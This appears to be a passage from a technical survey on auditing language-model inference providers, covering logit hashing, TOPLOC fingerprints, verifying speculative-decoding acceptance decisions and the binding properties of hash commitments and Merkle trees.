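Ambient runs a test network on a blockchain, where computers called miners generate text and others, called validators, check it. Under its *Proof of Logits*, the miner hashes the logits at every token, and a hash of the list of hashes serves as the proof for the whole reply. The hash at a chosen point is a progress marker. A validator picks a random token, asks the miner for the hash there, runs the model for that one token on the same context, and compares the two hashes.

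To compute the logits for token 2,000 of a reply, a model must first process the prompt and the 1,999 tokens before it. At the prefill speeds given earlier, this takes 10% to 17% as long as generating a 4,000-token reply, not counting the prompt. Ambient puts the verification overhead below 0.1% because it counts only one token of inference for checking a reply that may take 4,000 to generate. A validator could avoid most of the extra processing by taking the intermediate results from the miner, but it would then have to trust them.

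Rounding is a harder problem because a hash shows only whether two inputs are identical. If the miner computes 2, 1 and 0 and the validator computes 2.001, 0.999 and 0, their hashes will be as different as if the miner had used another model. With the commitments described earlier, the auditor compares the opened numbers and can allow for small differences, but Ambient's check requires the hashes to match.

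Rounding the logits before hashing them is the obvious remedy, but it fails for long lists. Two nearly equal numbers can still fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as 1.949 and 1.951 do when rounded to one decimal. If the machines differ by ε and the rounding step is Δ, this happens to a given entry with a probability of about ε/Δ. All V entries must round the same way for the hashes to match, so the chance of a match is about

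(1 − ε/Δ)^V.

With a rounding step 10,000 times larger than the noise and 128,256 entries, two honest machines have about a 1 in 370,000 chance of agreeing on every rounded entry, assuming the entries behave independently. For them to agree 99% of the time, the step would have to be nearly 13 million times the noise. With the example's noise of 0.001, the step would be about 13,000, and practically every logit of every model would round to zero.

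Ambient says that it generates hardware-agnostic representations of the logits, so that two machines running the same model produce the same fingerprint. In its explanation of Proof of Logits, Ambient does not describe these representations or say how often honest machines disagree, so its claim deserves caution until it publishes error rates. Hashing only a few large entries would help, since 20 entries would all round the same way 99.8% of the time with the step of 10,000. However, which entries are the largest could still change when two logits are nearly tied. Ambient also says that its interface does not yet return verification data to callers.

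A hash cannot be turned back into logits, so the auditor cannot replay the sampling step from it. Ambient's worked example picks the token with the highest logit, so it does not show how to replay random sampling. For that, the validator would have to use its own logits and the recorded seed.

### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the largest activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, replace the exact hash with a fingerprint that tolerates rounding. The fingerprint comes from the final hidden states. A final hidden state is the list of numbers, or activations, that the model has computed for a token just before the last matrix multiplication turns them into logits. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so the hidden states for 32 tokens take 262 KB. TOPLOC reduces these to 258 bytes in four steps:

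1. The provider lays the hidden states of 32 tokens end to end, which gives a list of 131,072 activations, and selects the 128 with the largest absolute values.
2. It looks for a number m, the modulus, such that the positions of these 128 activations all leave different remainders when divided by m. The positions can be too large for 2 bytes, but the remainders fit.
3. It treats each remainder as an x-coordinate and the 16 bits of the activation as a whole number y. It then computes the polynomial of degree at most 127 that passes through all 128 points. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which keeps every coefficient a whole number of limited size.
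4. It stores m and the 128 coefficients. At 2 bytes each, these 129 numbers take 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

A small case shows how the encoding works. Suppose the three largest activations are at positions 5, 12 and 30 and have the values 7, 3 and 9. Dividing by 7 leaves remainders of 5, 5 and 2, so two positions collide. Dividing by 8 leaves 5, 4 and 6, so m = 8 works. Modulo the prime 17, the polynomial through the points (5, 7), (4, 3) and (6, 9) is

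P(x) = 16x² + 13x + 1.

At x = 5, for example, this gives 466, which leaves 7 when divided by 17. The provider stores 8, 16, 13 and 1.

The auditor runs the model over the same tokens and finds its own three largest activations. If they are at the same positions, it evaluates P at 5, 4 and 6, gets 7, 3 and 9, and compares these with its own values. If it finds position 17 instead of 30, it evaluates P at 1 and gets 13, which is unrelated to the activation there. A substituted position therefore gives a wrong value, even though the fingerprint doesn't list the positions. Leaving out the positions also saves space, since storing 128 positions in 3 bytes each and their values in 2 bytes each would take 640 bytes.

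Honest machines will produce slightly different values and may select different activations near the cut-off. The auditor therefore counts how many values disagree in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. Where the exponents agree, the auditor measures the average and median difference in the remaining digits. The auditor rejects the fingerprint if any of these figures exceeds its threshold.

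Ong and colleagues tested whether the auditor would detect a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. They also varied the GPU type and the order of the computation, which should not cause a rejection. They report no false positives or false negatives. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025.

Karvonen and colleagues compared TOPLOC with their own methods, varying both the hardware and the faults. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts with three models, or about a million tokens per configuration. They report that TOPLOC's thresholds, which are the same for all models, fail to detect minor deviations such as quantization. But when they trained a classifier on TOPLOC's scores, it detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from relatively few tokens. The fingerprint evidently contains enough information to detect a quantized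 model, and the difficulty is setting a tolerance for each model and its hardware.

Activation-DiFR instead multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix that both parties generate from a shared seed. This compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between hidden states. In the hardest case tested, the provider used A100 chips, the auditor used H200 chips, and the fault was an 8-bit cache of the model's results for earlier tokens. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to separate faulty from honest runs almost perfectly, while TOPLOC needed 32.

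Neither fingerprint lets the auditor replay the sampling step, because 128 activations out of 131,072, or a handful of projected numbers, do not determine the logits. The *TOPLOC* preprint (2025) acknowledges that the method cannot check sampling or detect speculative decoding. A provider could also generate text with a cheaper model, then run that text through the advertised model to compute a fingerprint that would match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues call this kind of evidence a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". The auditor can close this gap by adding a fixed seed and computing the logits itself, but it must then allow for rounding near the boundaries.

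### The final hidden state

The provider can also store the whole final hidden state instead of the logits, which can be recomputed later. For Llama 3.1 8B this takes 8,192 bytes per token, about a sixtieth of the full logits, or about 4 MB for a 500-token reply. Song's FlashProve-Next uses this option. Its engine computes the logits as usual but never writes them out. For each token that the audit samples, the proof recomputes them from the committed hidden state and the committed weights of the last matrix.

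An auditor with access to the weights could do the same without a proof. To replay the sampling step, the auditor needs the record and the model's last matrix, which for Llama 3.1 8B has about 525 million entries, roughly a fifteenth of the model. The auditor doesn't have to run the other layers for this check. Rounding also matters less, since the two machines can differ only in the last multiplication, but a choice very close to a boundary can still come out differently on the two machines.

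Recording the hidden state loses nothing to truncation, because the hidden state determines a logit for every vocabulary entry. But the record doesn't include the logits that the engine actually used. If the provider tampers with the last multiplication, the hidden state will still look normal. Song's design catches the tampering only when the chosen token no longer fits the recomputed logits and the committed randomness. Tampering that doesn't change the chosen token goes undetected, but it also has no effect on the text.

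For a provider that already limits sampling to a few dozen tokens, storing those tokens with their logits seems the best compromise, because it takes less space than storing a hidden state and allows an exact replay. A provider that samples from the whole vocabulary is better off storing the hidden state. The sizes in the table are for Llama 3.1 8B, except the figure from Guo and colleagues. The replay column assumes the record also contains the seed, the counter and the settings.

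| What the record stores | Bytes per token | Can the auditor replay sampling from the record alone? | If the auditor's machine rounds differently | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 513,024 | Yes, exactly | It compares the numbers within a tolerance | Nothing |
| 50 largest logits with indices | 400 | Yes, if the sampler used only those 50 | It compares the numbers and allows for near-ties at the cut-off | All other logits |
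| Top-K indices (Guo and colleagues) | about 1,000 | No, the values are missing | It measures the change needed to make the list correct | All logit values |
| Hash of the logits (Ambient) | 32 with a typical hash | No | An exact hash fails; Ambient claims a representation that avoids this | Everything except equality |
| TOPLOC fingerprint (Ong and colleagues) | about 8 | No | It accepts differences below fixed thresholds | All but 128 activations per 32 tokens |
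| Final hidden state (Song) | 8,192 | No, it also needs the last matrix | Only the last multiplication adds noise to the replay | The logits that the engine actually used |

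## Recording acceptance bits when tokens are drafted first

The acceptance bit in the record matters only if the provider uses speculative decoding. A large model spends most of each generation step reading its weights from memory, so scoring five tokens in one pass takes little longer than scoring one. During ordinary generation, a server can't score several tokens at once because it doesn't have the next ones yet. In speculative decoding, the draft model guesses them one at a time, and the target model then scores all the guesses in a single pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently. The first paper reported a speedup of two to three times on a model with 11 billion weights, and the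 second reported 2 to 2.5 times on one with 70 billion.

In an example from *Vegas* (2026), the draft model proposes "The", "cat" and "sit". The server keeps the first two and replaces "sit" with "sat". The target model's pass also produced a token for the position after "sit", but the server discards it because it depended on "sit". In the next round, the server keeps all three drafted tokens, so it also keeps the extra token from that pass, a full stop. Each pass of the target model therefore yields at least one token, and at most one more than the number drafted.

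### The acceptance rule

Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to token x, and p(x) the probability that the target model gives it. The draft model samples x from q. The server then draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps x if u is below

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

If it rejects x, it draws a replacement y from the positive part of p − q, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

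p′(y) = max(0, p(y) − q(y)) / Σ_z max(0, p(z) − q(z)).

The replacement is always a token that the draft model proposes too rarely, and this exactly makes up the shortfall. A token y can reach the text in two ways. The draft model can propose it and the server keep it, which has probability

q(y) · min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y)).

Or the server can reject some draft and pick y as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ_z min(p(z), q(z)), which equals Σ_z max(0, p(z) − q(z)) because p adds up to 1. This is also the denominator of p′, so the two cancel and the second way has probability max(0, p(y) − q(y)). Together the two ways give

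min(p(y), q(y)) + max(0, p(y) − q(y)) = p(y).

The proof works for any draft model, and a bad draft model only makes generation slower. In the unreviewed preprint *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated this way with as many from the target model alone and found no statistically detectable difference.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, with p = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The draft model proposes A, which the server should keep with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The random number is u = 0.72, so the server rejects A. The positive part of p − q is (0, 0.2, 0), so the replacement must be B. Over many draws, A appears with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. B appears with probability 0.3 as a draft and 0.2 as a replacement, for a total of 0.5.

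If the provider flips the acceptance bit from 0 to 1, the client receives A instead of B, and the model continues the reply from A. If the provider accepts every draft, the client gets the draft model's distribution, with A half the time and B 30% of the time. Song calls this cheat unverified speculative decoding. It is tempting because the draft model that works best is usually about a hundred times smaller than the target, as Leviathan and colleagues found.

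Even if such a provider records honest logits for the text afterward, the acceptance test will fail at 20% of positions like this one, so an auditor who checks 20 such positions has about a 99% chance of finding a violation.

Some servers depart from the rule for speed or simplicity. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), a widely used approximation draws the replacement from p instead of p′, so the server doesn't need all of q. In the example, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) loosens the acceptance test, keeping x if p(x)/q(x) is at least u minus a tolerance that depends on how uncertain the target model is. With a tolerance of 0.15, the server would keep A at u = 0.72. If it still drew replacements from p′, A would appear 37.5%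 of the time and B 42.5%. A client might accept either shortcut for a lower price, but the provider should name it in the sampling settings, because the recorded numbers would otherwise contradict the bit.

### What the record needs besides the bit

To recompute the acceptance bit, the auditor needs the drafted token, both models' probabilities and u. After a rejection, it also needs the random number that picked the replacement. The output text doesn't contain the rejected token. The auditor could draw it again from q with the same randomness, but a rounding difference might produce a different token, so it is safer to store it.

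The provider must commit to the draft model as well as the target model. The proof allows any q that is fixed before anyone knows the random numbers. Suppose the draft model used the inverse transform with the number 0.20, which falls in A's stretch, and the server should then have rejected A because u was 0.72. A provider that can make up q afterward could record q = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the same as p. The number 0.20 still gives A, but the ratio p(A)/q(A) is now 1, so A passes the test. The auditor can catch this by rerunning the committed draft model, which adds little to the compute needed to rerun the target.

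The server needs separate random numbers to draft a token, decide whether to accept it, and choose a replacement. Suppose the target model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities p = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and the draft model gives them q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The server keeps a drafted A only if a uniform random number u is below 0.5. If it rejects A, it should replace it with B two thirds of the time and C one third. But if it reuses u to choose the replacement, picking B when u is below 0.667, it picks B only one third of the time, because rejection means u is at least 0.5. Overall, B then appears with probability 0.3 and C with 0.4, instead of 0.4 and 0.3. The provider can avoid this by deriving each number from a hash of the seed, the token's position and a label such as "draft", "accept" or "replace".

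A record for a drafted token needn't be much larger than an ordinary one. Leviathan and colleagues apply filters such as top-k to p and q before the acceptance test. If the target's filter keeps 50 tokens, p is zero for all others, so any replacement must be among those 50. After a rejection, the provider can store the draft model's probabilities for the same 50 tokens, plus its probability for the rejected token if that isn't one of them. The 50 probabilities add 200 bytes to the 400 for the target's logits. For an accepted token, the only draft probability the provider needs to store is q(x).

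With all these values, the bit is redundant, because the auditor can compute it. The auditor can also avoid a division by checking whether

u · q(x) < p(x).

In the first example, 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36, which is more than 0.3, so the server had to reject A. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison when a client and a server apply the test to encrypted probabilities. The protocol should also specify what happens when the two sides are equal. Leviathan and colleagues keep the token in that case, while Chordiya rejects it. A tie has probability zero for exact real numbers, but it can happen on a computer, which draws u from a finite set. If u is 0 and the target model gives x a probability of 0, Leviathan and colleagues' rule keeps a token that the target model could never produce, so Chordiya's strict inequality is safer.

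The bit is still worth recording because the auditor's rerun may give a different result when u is near the threshold. Suppose u is 0.599 and the provider's machine computes p(A) = 0.300, so the threshold is 0.600 and the machine keeps A. The auditor's machine computes 0.299, so its threshold is 0.598 and it rejects A. If the record contains the provider's own probabilities, the auditor can repeat the decision exactly. If it contains only a fingerprint, the auditor can at least see from the bit that the provider's machine kept A, and check whether rounding explains the disagreement. The auditor should rely on the bit only in such close cases, because otherwise the provider could set it freely.

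Speculative decoding may add to the rounding differences, because the target model scores several positions in one pass. Chordiya found that on one laptop setup with a quantized model, scoring the final tokens in a batch of five instead of one at a time changed the logits by up to about 0.1. An increase of 0.1 in A's logit would raise p(A) from 0.30 to 0.32 and the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64, so the two computations would give different acceptance bits about 4% of the time when A was drafted. The differences may well be smaller on server hardware, but the auditor should calibrate its tolerance on passes that score several drafts at once.

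### Accept, reject and bonus

A single bit doesn't cover the extra token at the end of a fully accepted round, since nobody drafted it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use three modes in their proposal for auditing speculative decoding:

- **Accept:** the token is a draft that the server kept.
- **Reject:** the token is a replacement drawn from p′.
- **Bonus:** the server kept every draft in the round and drew this token directly from p.

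In the "cat" example, the mode is accept for "The" and "cat", reject for "sat" and bonus for the full stop. The text alone doesn't show the mode, because the same token can be a kept draft or a replacement for a rejected one. The two cases involve different random numbers.

Karvonen and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the server records the mode of every output token. The auditor runs the draft and target models once each over the prompt and complete reply to get both models' probabilities at every position. It then computes how likely each token is under the recorded mode and seed, allowing for rounding noise in both models. The target model's single pass accounts for most of the computation. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the procedure, because the version of vLLM they used didn't support speculative decoding. They also warn that other variants of speculative decoding have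 different acceptance rules, each of which would need its own modes and checks.

One way the auditor can check a recorded mode is to compare the draft token with its replacement. After a correct rejection, the two cannot be equal, because the server only rejects x when q(x) is greater than p(x), and p′(x) is then zero. So a record is wrong if its mode is reject and its draft and replacement are the same token. In the first example, a server that took the shortcut of drawing replacements from p instead of p′ would produce such a record after 30% of rejections.

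Telling an accepted draft token from a bonus token is harder, because it depends on where the round ended. If the provider could decide afterwards which kind a position held, it would have two sets of random numbers to choose from. A token with a probability of 10% would then be available about 19% of the time. The provider should therefore fix the number of drafts per round in advance or set it by a public rule, and each record should include its place in the round. With three drafts per round, a bonus token is valid only at the fourth place, after three accepted drafts. The auditor would have to open the earlier records of the round to confirm this.

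### Keeping only drafts that match the target's choice

Under a simpler rule, the target model samples its own token at every position, and the server keeps the drafted token only if the two match. At the first mismatch, the server uses the target's token and discards the remaining drafts. Every output token is therefore one the target model sampled, so the output follows p. *ReAnchor* (2026) uses this rule and points out that it doesn't need the draft model's probabilities.

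If the two models sample independently, they often disagree by chance. In the first example they pick the same token with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34, while the acceptance rule keeps 80% of drafted tokens. Even a draft model identical to the target would match it only 38% of the time. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) makes the same objection and notes that no rule can keep a single drafted token more often than the acceptance rule does.

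Most of these mismatches disappear if both models use the same noise. Suppose Gumbel-max sampling gives A, B and C the noise values from the earlier example, −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding them to the logarithms of p gives −1.39, 0.81 and −1.24, so the target model outputs B. Adding them to the logarithms of q gives −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so the draft model also outputs B, although A is more likely under q.

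*On the SPOT* (Shlomi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound on how often two such choices agree. The probability of a match is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. Here δ is 0.2, so the bound is 67%, and the actual probability is 77%. With four drafted tokens per round and the same acceptance rate at every position, the acceptance rule would produce an average of 3.36 tokens per pass, compared with 3.15 for matching with shared noise and 1.51 for independent matching.

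| Rule | Drafts kept in the example | Output follows | What the auditor needs to replay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test and replacement | 80% | the target model | p, q, the drafted token, up to three random numbers and the mode |
| Matching with independent noise | 34% | the target model | p and the target's noise |
| Matching with shared Gumbel noise | 77% | the target model | p and the shared noise |
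| Keeping every draft | 100% | the draft model | q and the draft's noise |

Matching makes the audit much simpler. The text depends only on the target model's logits and the noise, so the auditor can use the ordinary sampling check and doesn't need q, the mode or the draft model's weights. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) calls such schemes drafter-invariant, because the same seed gives the same output whichever draft model the server uses. A provider could switch to a better draft model mid-reply without publishing a new commitment. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the idea to servers that draft several candidates for the same position.

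FlashProve-Next also relies on matching, and Song reports a machine-checked proof that this gives the same result as sampling one token at a time. This holds for the logits of the pass that checks the drafts. Generating the same text without drafts might round the logits differently, so the record has to contain the logits from the checking pass.

Song's buckets of 32 tokens lower the acceptance rate. He simulated a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens with random logits and added noise to imitate a draft model. At a medium noise level, the draft and main models chose the same token 85% of the time with plain Gumbel-max, 74% with the buckets and 30% with the inverse transform alone. The inverse transform matches less often because adding 0.05 to an early token's probability shifts the intervals of later tokens by up to 0.05, which can be much more than their width. With four drafts per round, the drop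 from 85% to 74% would reduce the tokens per pass by about a fifth. Song hasn't measured acceptance with real models.

Shlomi and colleagues tested shared noise on real models, but these were diffusion language models, which fill in blank positions in an order the model determines. At temperatures up to 1, the models nearly always picked their most likely token, so shared and independent noise needed almost the same number of target passes. At temperature 1.5, independent noise needed 11% to 18% more passes than shared noise with two of the drafting methods. At temperature 2, one of these methods needed about 187 passes with shared noise and 258 with independent noise, compared with 267 without drafting. However, these largest gains came at a temperature where the model solved none of the test problems.

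The experiments also included a shortcut that keeps a drafted token if it is the target model's most likely token, even when the temperature is above zero. At temperature 1.5, the shortcut made the model choose its most likely token about 92% of the time, when it should have done so 89.4% of the time. An auditor with the recorded noise would notice that some tokens don't match that noise.

Matching with shared Gumbel noise looks like the better choice for a provider that expects audits. In the example, it produces about 6% fewer tokens per pass, but the provider doesn't have to commit to the draft model or explain how each token arose. The acceptance test still makes sense when the two models differ a lot or the provider can't change its serving software.

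### The drafts after a rejection

When the server rejects a draft token, it discards all later drafts in the round, because they continue from a token that isn't in the text. The provider doesn't need to commit to these later drafts. They don't affect the reply, and the auditor doesn't need them to check any token the client received. Under the acceptance rule, the only discarded token worth recording is the first rejected one, because it explains the replacement.

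The provider still has to remove every trace of the rejected suffix from the model's state. This can take extra work if the model has recurrent layers, where each token changes a running state. *Libtt* (2026), a compiler and runtime for Tenstorrent processors, saves the state after every candidate token and restores the one saved after the last token the server kept. If a server got this wrong, a rejected "sit" would still influence the words after "sat". The auditor would see a difference in the logits, since its rerun contains only the tokens in the text.

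Each random number should be tied to a position in the text rather than to a drafting attempt. If the draft model proposes a token for position 4 and the server discards it because of a rejection at position 3, the next draft for position 4 can use the same number. The rejection at position 3 didn't depend on that number, so reusing it doesn't bias the result. If each attempt used a new number, a provider could claim extra rejected rounds to skip numbers it disliked, and the auditor would need a record of every discarded draft to disprove the claim.

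A provider may want to keep the discarded drafts anyway, for example to investigate a fault in the draft model. It should then store them in a separate list that the auditor doesn't sample. Otherwise it could add thousands of correctly computed drafts that never reached the client, and the auditor would mostly sample those. Song excludes rejected drafts from the computation that his audit samples, so a provider can't use them to make its cheating less likely to be sampled.

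## Binding: making each record open in only one way

A complete record helps the auditor only if the commitment prevents the provider from swapping it for a more convenient one after the audit begins. The commitment can fail to do this even with a sound hash function, because the provider may be able to interpret the same bytes as two different records or present a genuine record in the wrong place.

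### The binding game

A commitment scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Setup chooses the public parameters. For a salted hash, these are the hash function, the length of the salt and the rule for writing a record as bytes.
- Commit(m, r) takes a message m and a salt r and returns the commitment c.
- Verify(c, m, r) returns 1 if m and r are a valid opening of c, and 0 otherwise.

The formal definition of binding is a game. The adversary receives the public parameters and outputs one commitment c with two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′). It wins if the messages differ and both openings are valid. The scheme is binding if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance ε of winning:

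Pr[m ≠ m′, Verify(c, m, r) = 1 and Verify(c, m′, r′) = 1] ≤ ε.

In an audit, the adversary is the provider, who creates the commitment c. *Fingerprinting Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses commitments to prove who owns an image-generating model, but in its game the adversary receives an honestly made commitment and must find another opening for it.

That game would miss some flaws that matter in an audit. For example, a scheme could return an ordinary hash unless the salt is all zeros, in which case it returns 0. An honest party will practically never draw 256 zero bits, so honest commitments are safe. But a provider could choose that salt on purpose and later open the commitment to any record. Li and colleagues also count a new salt for the same message as a win. An auditor doesn't need this stricter rule, because the record is the same either way.

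### From binding to collisions

Let Enc be a rule that encodes a message and a salt as one byte string, with different pairs always giving different strings. The commitment is c = H(Enc(m, r)), where H is the hash function. An adversary who wins the binding game has found two different strings, Enc(m, r) and Enc(m′, r′), with the same hash, which is a collision in H. So breaking binding is at least as hard as finding a collision. This argument doesn't require the salt to be random or secret, because the salt is there to hide the message.

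There are more possible records than hash values, so collisions must exist, and binding depends on how long it takes to find one. Among q hashes there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−n if the hash has n bits. The chance of a collision therefore reaches one half after about 1.18 × 2^(n/2) hashes. For a 256-bit hash this is about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine computing a trillion hashes a second would need about 10^19 years.

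If the provider keeps only the first 64 bits of each hash, the work of finding a collision falls to about 2^32 (4.3 billion) hashes. To cheat, it needs a record that justifies token A and one that justifies token B to have the same shortened hash. It can hash each record with 2^32 different salts, which gives 2^64 pairs and a 63% chance of a match. One graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so this takes about nine seconds. At the same speed, finding a second opening for an honestly made 64-bit commitment would take nearly 600 years, so a designer who considered only that attack would badly overestimate the protection.

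Shortening the hashes saves very little space. In a Merkle tree of 1,024 records, the ten hashes in an opening would shrink from 320 bytes to 80. A long hash can still be unsafe if the function has a flaw. SHA-1, an older function, produces 160-bit hashes, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 hash computations, but researchers found one in 2017 with about 2^63.

### One string of bytes, two records

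The argument for binding assumed that different pairs of record and salt give different strings. If the software simply joins the two and both can vary in length, this is false. Suppose the record has one byte per logit and lists only the logits that survived the top-p filter, so its length varies. The provider hashes these five bytes:

02 01 00 9f 3c

It can open the commitment as the logits 2 and 1 with the salt 00 9f 3c, or as the logits 2, 1 and 0 with the salt 9f 3c. With u = 0.70, the shorter list gives token A, because A's interval ends at 0.731. The longer list gives token B, because A's interval then ends at 0.665.

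A rerun may not show which list is right. Suppose the top-p threshold is 0.91. A and B have a combined probability of 0.90997, just below the threshold, so the filter keeps C. A tiny rounding difference that raised this total to 0.91 would remove C, so the auditor would have to accept either list.

One remedy is to put the number of logits first. The two openings then start with 02 and 03, so they no longer hash the same bytes. Another is to fix the length of the salt. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, do this in an unreviewed system for auditing a provider that trains a model for a client. For each training step i, the provider publishes

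c_i = BLAKE3(B_i ‖ ω_i),

where B_i is the record and ω_i is a salt of exactly 256 bits. As long as the auditor rejects salts of any other length, the last 32 bytes are always the salt and everything before them is the record. The prototype uses public salts, which gives up secrecy but doesn't weaken binding.

Even with a fixed salt, a record can be read in more than one way if the boundaries between its parts are unclear. If the software writes the position and the token number as plain digits, one after the other, "123" could mean token 23 at position 1 or token 3 at position 12. Song's encoding of client requests avoids this by giving every part a type and a length, and it also distinguishes a missing value from an empty one.

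The commitment also needs to cover the number format, because the same bytes can represent different values. The four bytes 40 00 3f 80 represent the two logits 2 and 1 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but a single logit of about 2.004 in the usual 32-bit format. A provider that commits only to the bytes can choose between these interpretations later. Text formats can be ambiguous too. If a record in JSON, a common text format for data, contains both "u": 0.60 and "u": 0.70, some programs will keep the first value and others the last.

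The opposite problem is that one number can have several encodings. A text file can express the same u as 0.7, 0.70 or 7e-1, and floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero. Two machines that follow the protocol correctly could therefore compute equal logits but get different hashes, though this doesn't let the provider open a commitment to a different number. To prevent such mismatches, the protocol should allow only one encoding of each value. Song's FlashProve-Next treats a computation as incorrect if it uses any value in a non-standard encoding.

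### Leaves and inner nodes

A Merkle tree has a similar ambiguity if it hashes records and pairs of hashes in the same way. Suppose each record m is 32 bytes long, perhaps because it is itself a hash of the token's data, and the salt also has 32 bytes. A leaf is then a hash of 64 bytes, and so is an inner node. The provider can exploit this as follows:

1. It writes a false record f, picks a salt s, and computes x = Hash(f ‖ s).
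2. It uses x as the salt for the honest record m, so the leaf is Hash(m ‖ x).
3. At the audit, it can open the leaf as the record m with the salt x.
4. Or it can claim that the leaf is an inner node with the children m and x, and open x to the false record f with the salt s.

In the last case, the auditor treats m as the hash of a neighbouring branch and never asks what is below it. The trick takes one extra hash and no searching. An auditor who knows the depth of the tree would notice that the path is one step too long, but the usual defence is domain separation, which means adding a different label to each kind of input before hashing it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, puts a 0 byte before each leaf and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes. FlashProve-Next computes each leaf as

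ℓ_a = H(leaf label, a, salt_a, Enc(v_a)),

where a is the leaf's address in the tree and v_a is the complete value stored there. The root has its own label.

### Genuine records in the wrong place

A provider might commit to the logits, the random number and the acceptance bit separately, so that it can later reveal one without the others. If the commitments aren't labelled with their token positions, the provider can mix values from different positions. Suppose the logits for tokens A, B and C at position 3 are 2, 1 and 0, and the random number is 0.70, which selects B. If the random number at position 7 is 0.30, the provider can pair it with the logits from position 3 to get A, and every opening will still be valid. In a 500-token reply, the provider could choose among 500 random numbers at each position, and at least one of them would select a given token with a probability of 1% about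 99.3% of the time.

The combined record prevents this because one hash covers all three parts. If the provider needs to open the parts separately, each needs its own label with the session, position and field name.

Xia and colleagues also link each record to the one before it. Each record contains the step number, a fingerprint of the agreed training settings, hashes of the model's state before and after the step, and a hash of the previous commitment. The first record refers instead to the settings, the training data and the starting weights. As with the running digest of tokens, changing one record invalidates every later link, so the last commitment fixes the whole chain. The provider also builds a Merkle tree over the same commitments.

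The links fix the order of the records but don't ensure that the records are consistent with each other. A provider could record one state as the result of step 3 and a different one as the start of step 4, so the auditor has to compare them. Song removes the possibility of a mismatch by storing each intermediate value only once. The operation that produces a value and every operation that uses it refer to the same leaf.

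Binding also doesn't prevent copying. In a network where several machines run the same model, one machine could publish another's commitment as its own without running the model itself, wait for the other machine to open it, and then repeat the opening. The copied commitment still opens to only one record, so binding is not violated. The session identifier in each record already exposes a commitment reused from an old session. In such a network, the record must also identify the machine that produced it, so that a copied record would show the wrong machine.

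*TensorCommitments* uses commitments without salt, so two parties that commit to identical data always get the same result and can compare them. If two companies each run part of a model, both commit to the intermediate values that pass between them, and a mismatch shows where something went wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because the second company could have copied the first one's commitment.

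### Encrypting a record does not commit to it

A provider could encrypt its records, send them to the client with the reply, and release the key later, instead of storing the records until the audit. But the provider may be able to prepare two keys that decrypt the same encrypted data to two different records.

Common encryption methods combine the message bit by bit with a stream of random-looking bits derived from the key, so decrypting the same ciphertext with a different key can give a different message. If the record is just an acceptance bit, about half of all other keys will flip it. For longer records, the provider can search for two keys that decrypt the same ciphertext to two different chosen records, much as it would search for a hash collision. With 32-bit records, this takes only about 65,000 keys for each record.

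Authenticated encryption adds a tag that reveals tampering, but the tag only protects against people who don't know the key. In AES-GCM, a widely used method, the tag is the sum of the encrypted blocks, each multiplied by a number that depends on the key and the block's position, plus a final term that also depends on the key. Suppose the provider leaves one block X free. Let h_1 and h_2 be the numbers that multiply X under the two keys, and let a_1 and a_2 be the sums of all the other terms. The tags agree if

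X·h_1 + a_1 = X·h_2 + a_2.

The provider knows both keys, so it can solve this equation for X with one division. In the arithmetic that AES-GCM uses, addition and subtraction are the same, so X = (a_1 + a_2)/(h_1 + h_2). The block X decrypts to nonsense under both keys, but the provider can hide it in a part of the record that the auditor's software ignores, such as padding.

In 2018, Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs, Thomas Ristenpart and Joanne Woodage used this weakness against Facebook's system for reporting abusive messages. They created an encrypted image that the recipient could see but that did not appear in the abuse report. Their test image showed a salamander, so the attack became known as "invisible salamanders".

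The provider can fix the problem by publishing a hash of the key together with the encrypted record. It then can't switch keys without finding a hash collision, and a given key decrypts the record in only one way. A salted hash of the record also works. FlashProve-Next uses a salted hash for the model's hidden reasoning, which it encrypts and gives to the client to send back with the next message. This separate hash covers the reasoning, the session, the turn number and the hash from the previous turn.

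### Binding a whole response

A commitment to a list needs position binding: nobody can open the same position to two different values. For a Merkle tree, this follows from the collision resistance of the hash. If a provider had two valid openings of position 3 with different records, the two paths would start from different inputs and end at the same root. Somewhere on the way up, two different inputs must then have produced the same hash, which is a collision.

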